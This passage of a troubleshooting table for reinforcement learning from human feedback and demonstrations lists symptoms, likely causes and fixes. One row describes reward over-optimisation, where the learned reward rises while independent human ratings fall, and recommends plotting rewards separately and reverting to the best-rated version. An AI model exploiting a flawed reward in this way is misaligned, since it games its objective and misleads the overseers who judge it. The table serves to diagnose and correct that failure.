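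| Performance improves early, then levels off too low | Guidance that lasts too long, such as the imitation margin that held the learner back in Enduro; guidance that ends before the learner can manage alone; a demonstrator whom the system assumes to be the best | Switch the guidance off in a copy of the run and keep training. Try several end points, since *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* found that stopping too early also hurts. |
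| The learned reward rises while independent ratings fall | Over-optimisation, often of one flawed reward within a sum; labelling that stopped while the policy kept changing | Plot each reward separately. Ask people to compare recent clips. Go back to the version with the best independent ratings. |
| Results improve when a signal is removed | A wrong model of how people give that feedback; too high a β or weight; sources with different goals; penalties that pull the network in opposite directions | Repeat the runs to rule out chance. Inspect cases where the sources disagree. Re-estimate β for that signal, and test whether it helps at a lower weight. |
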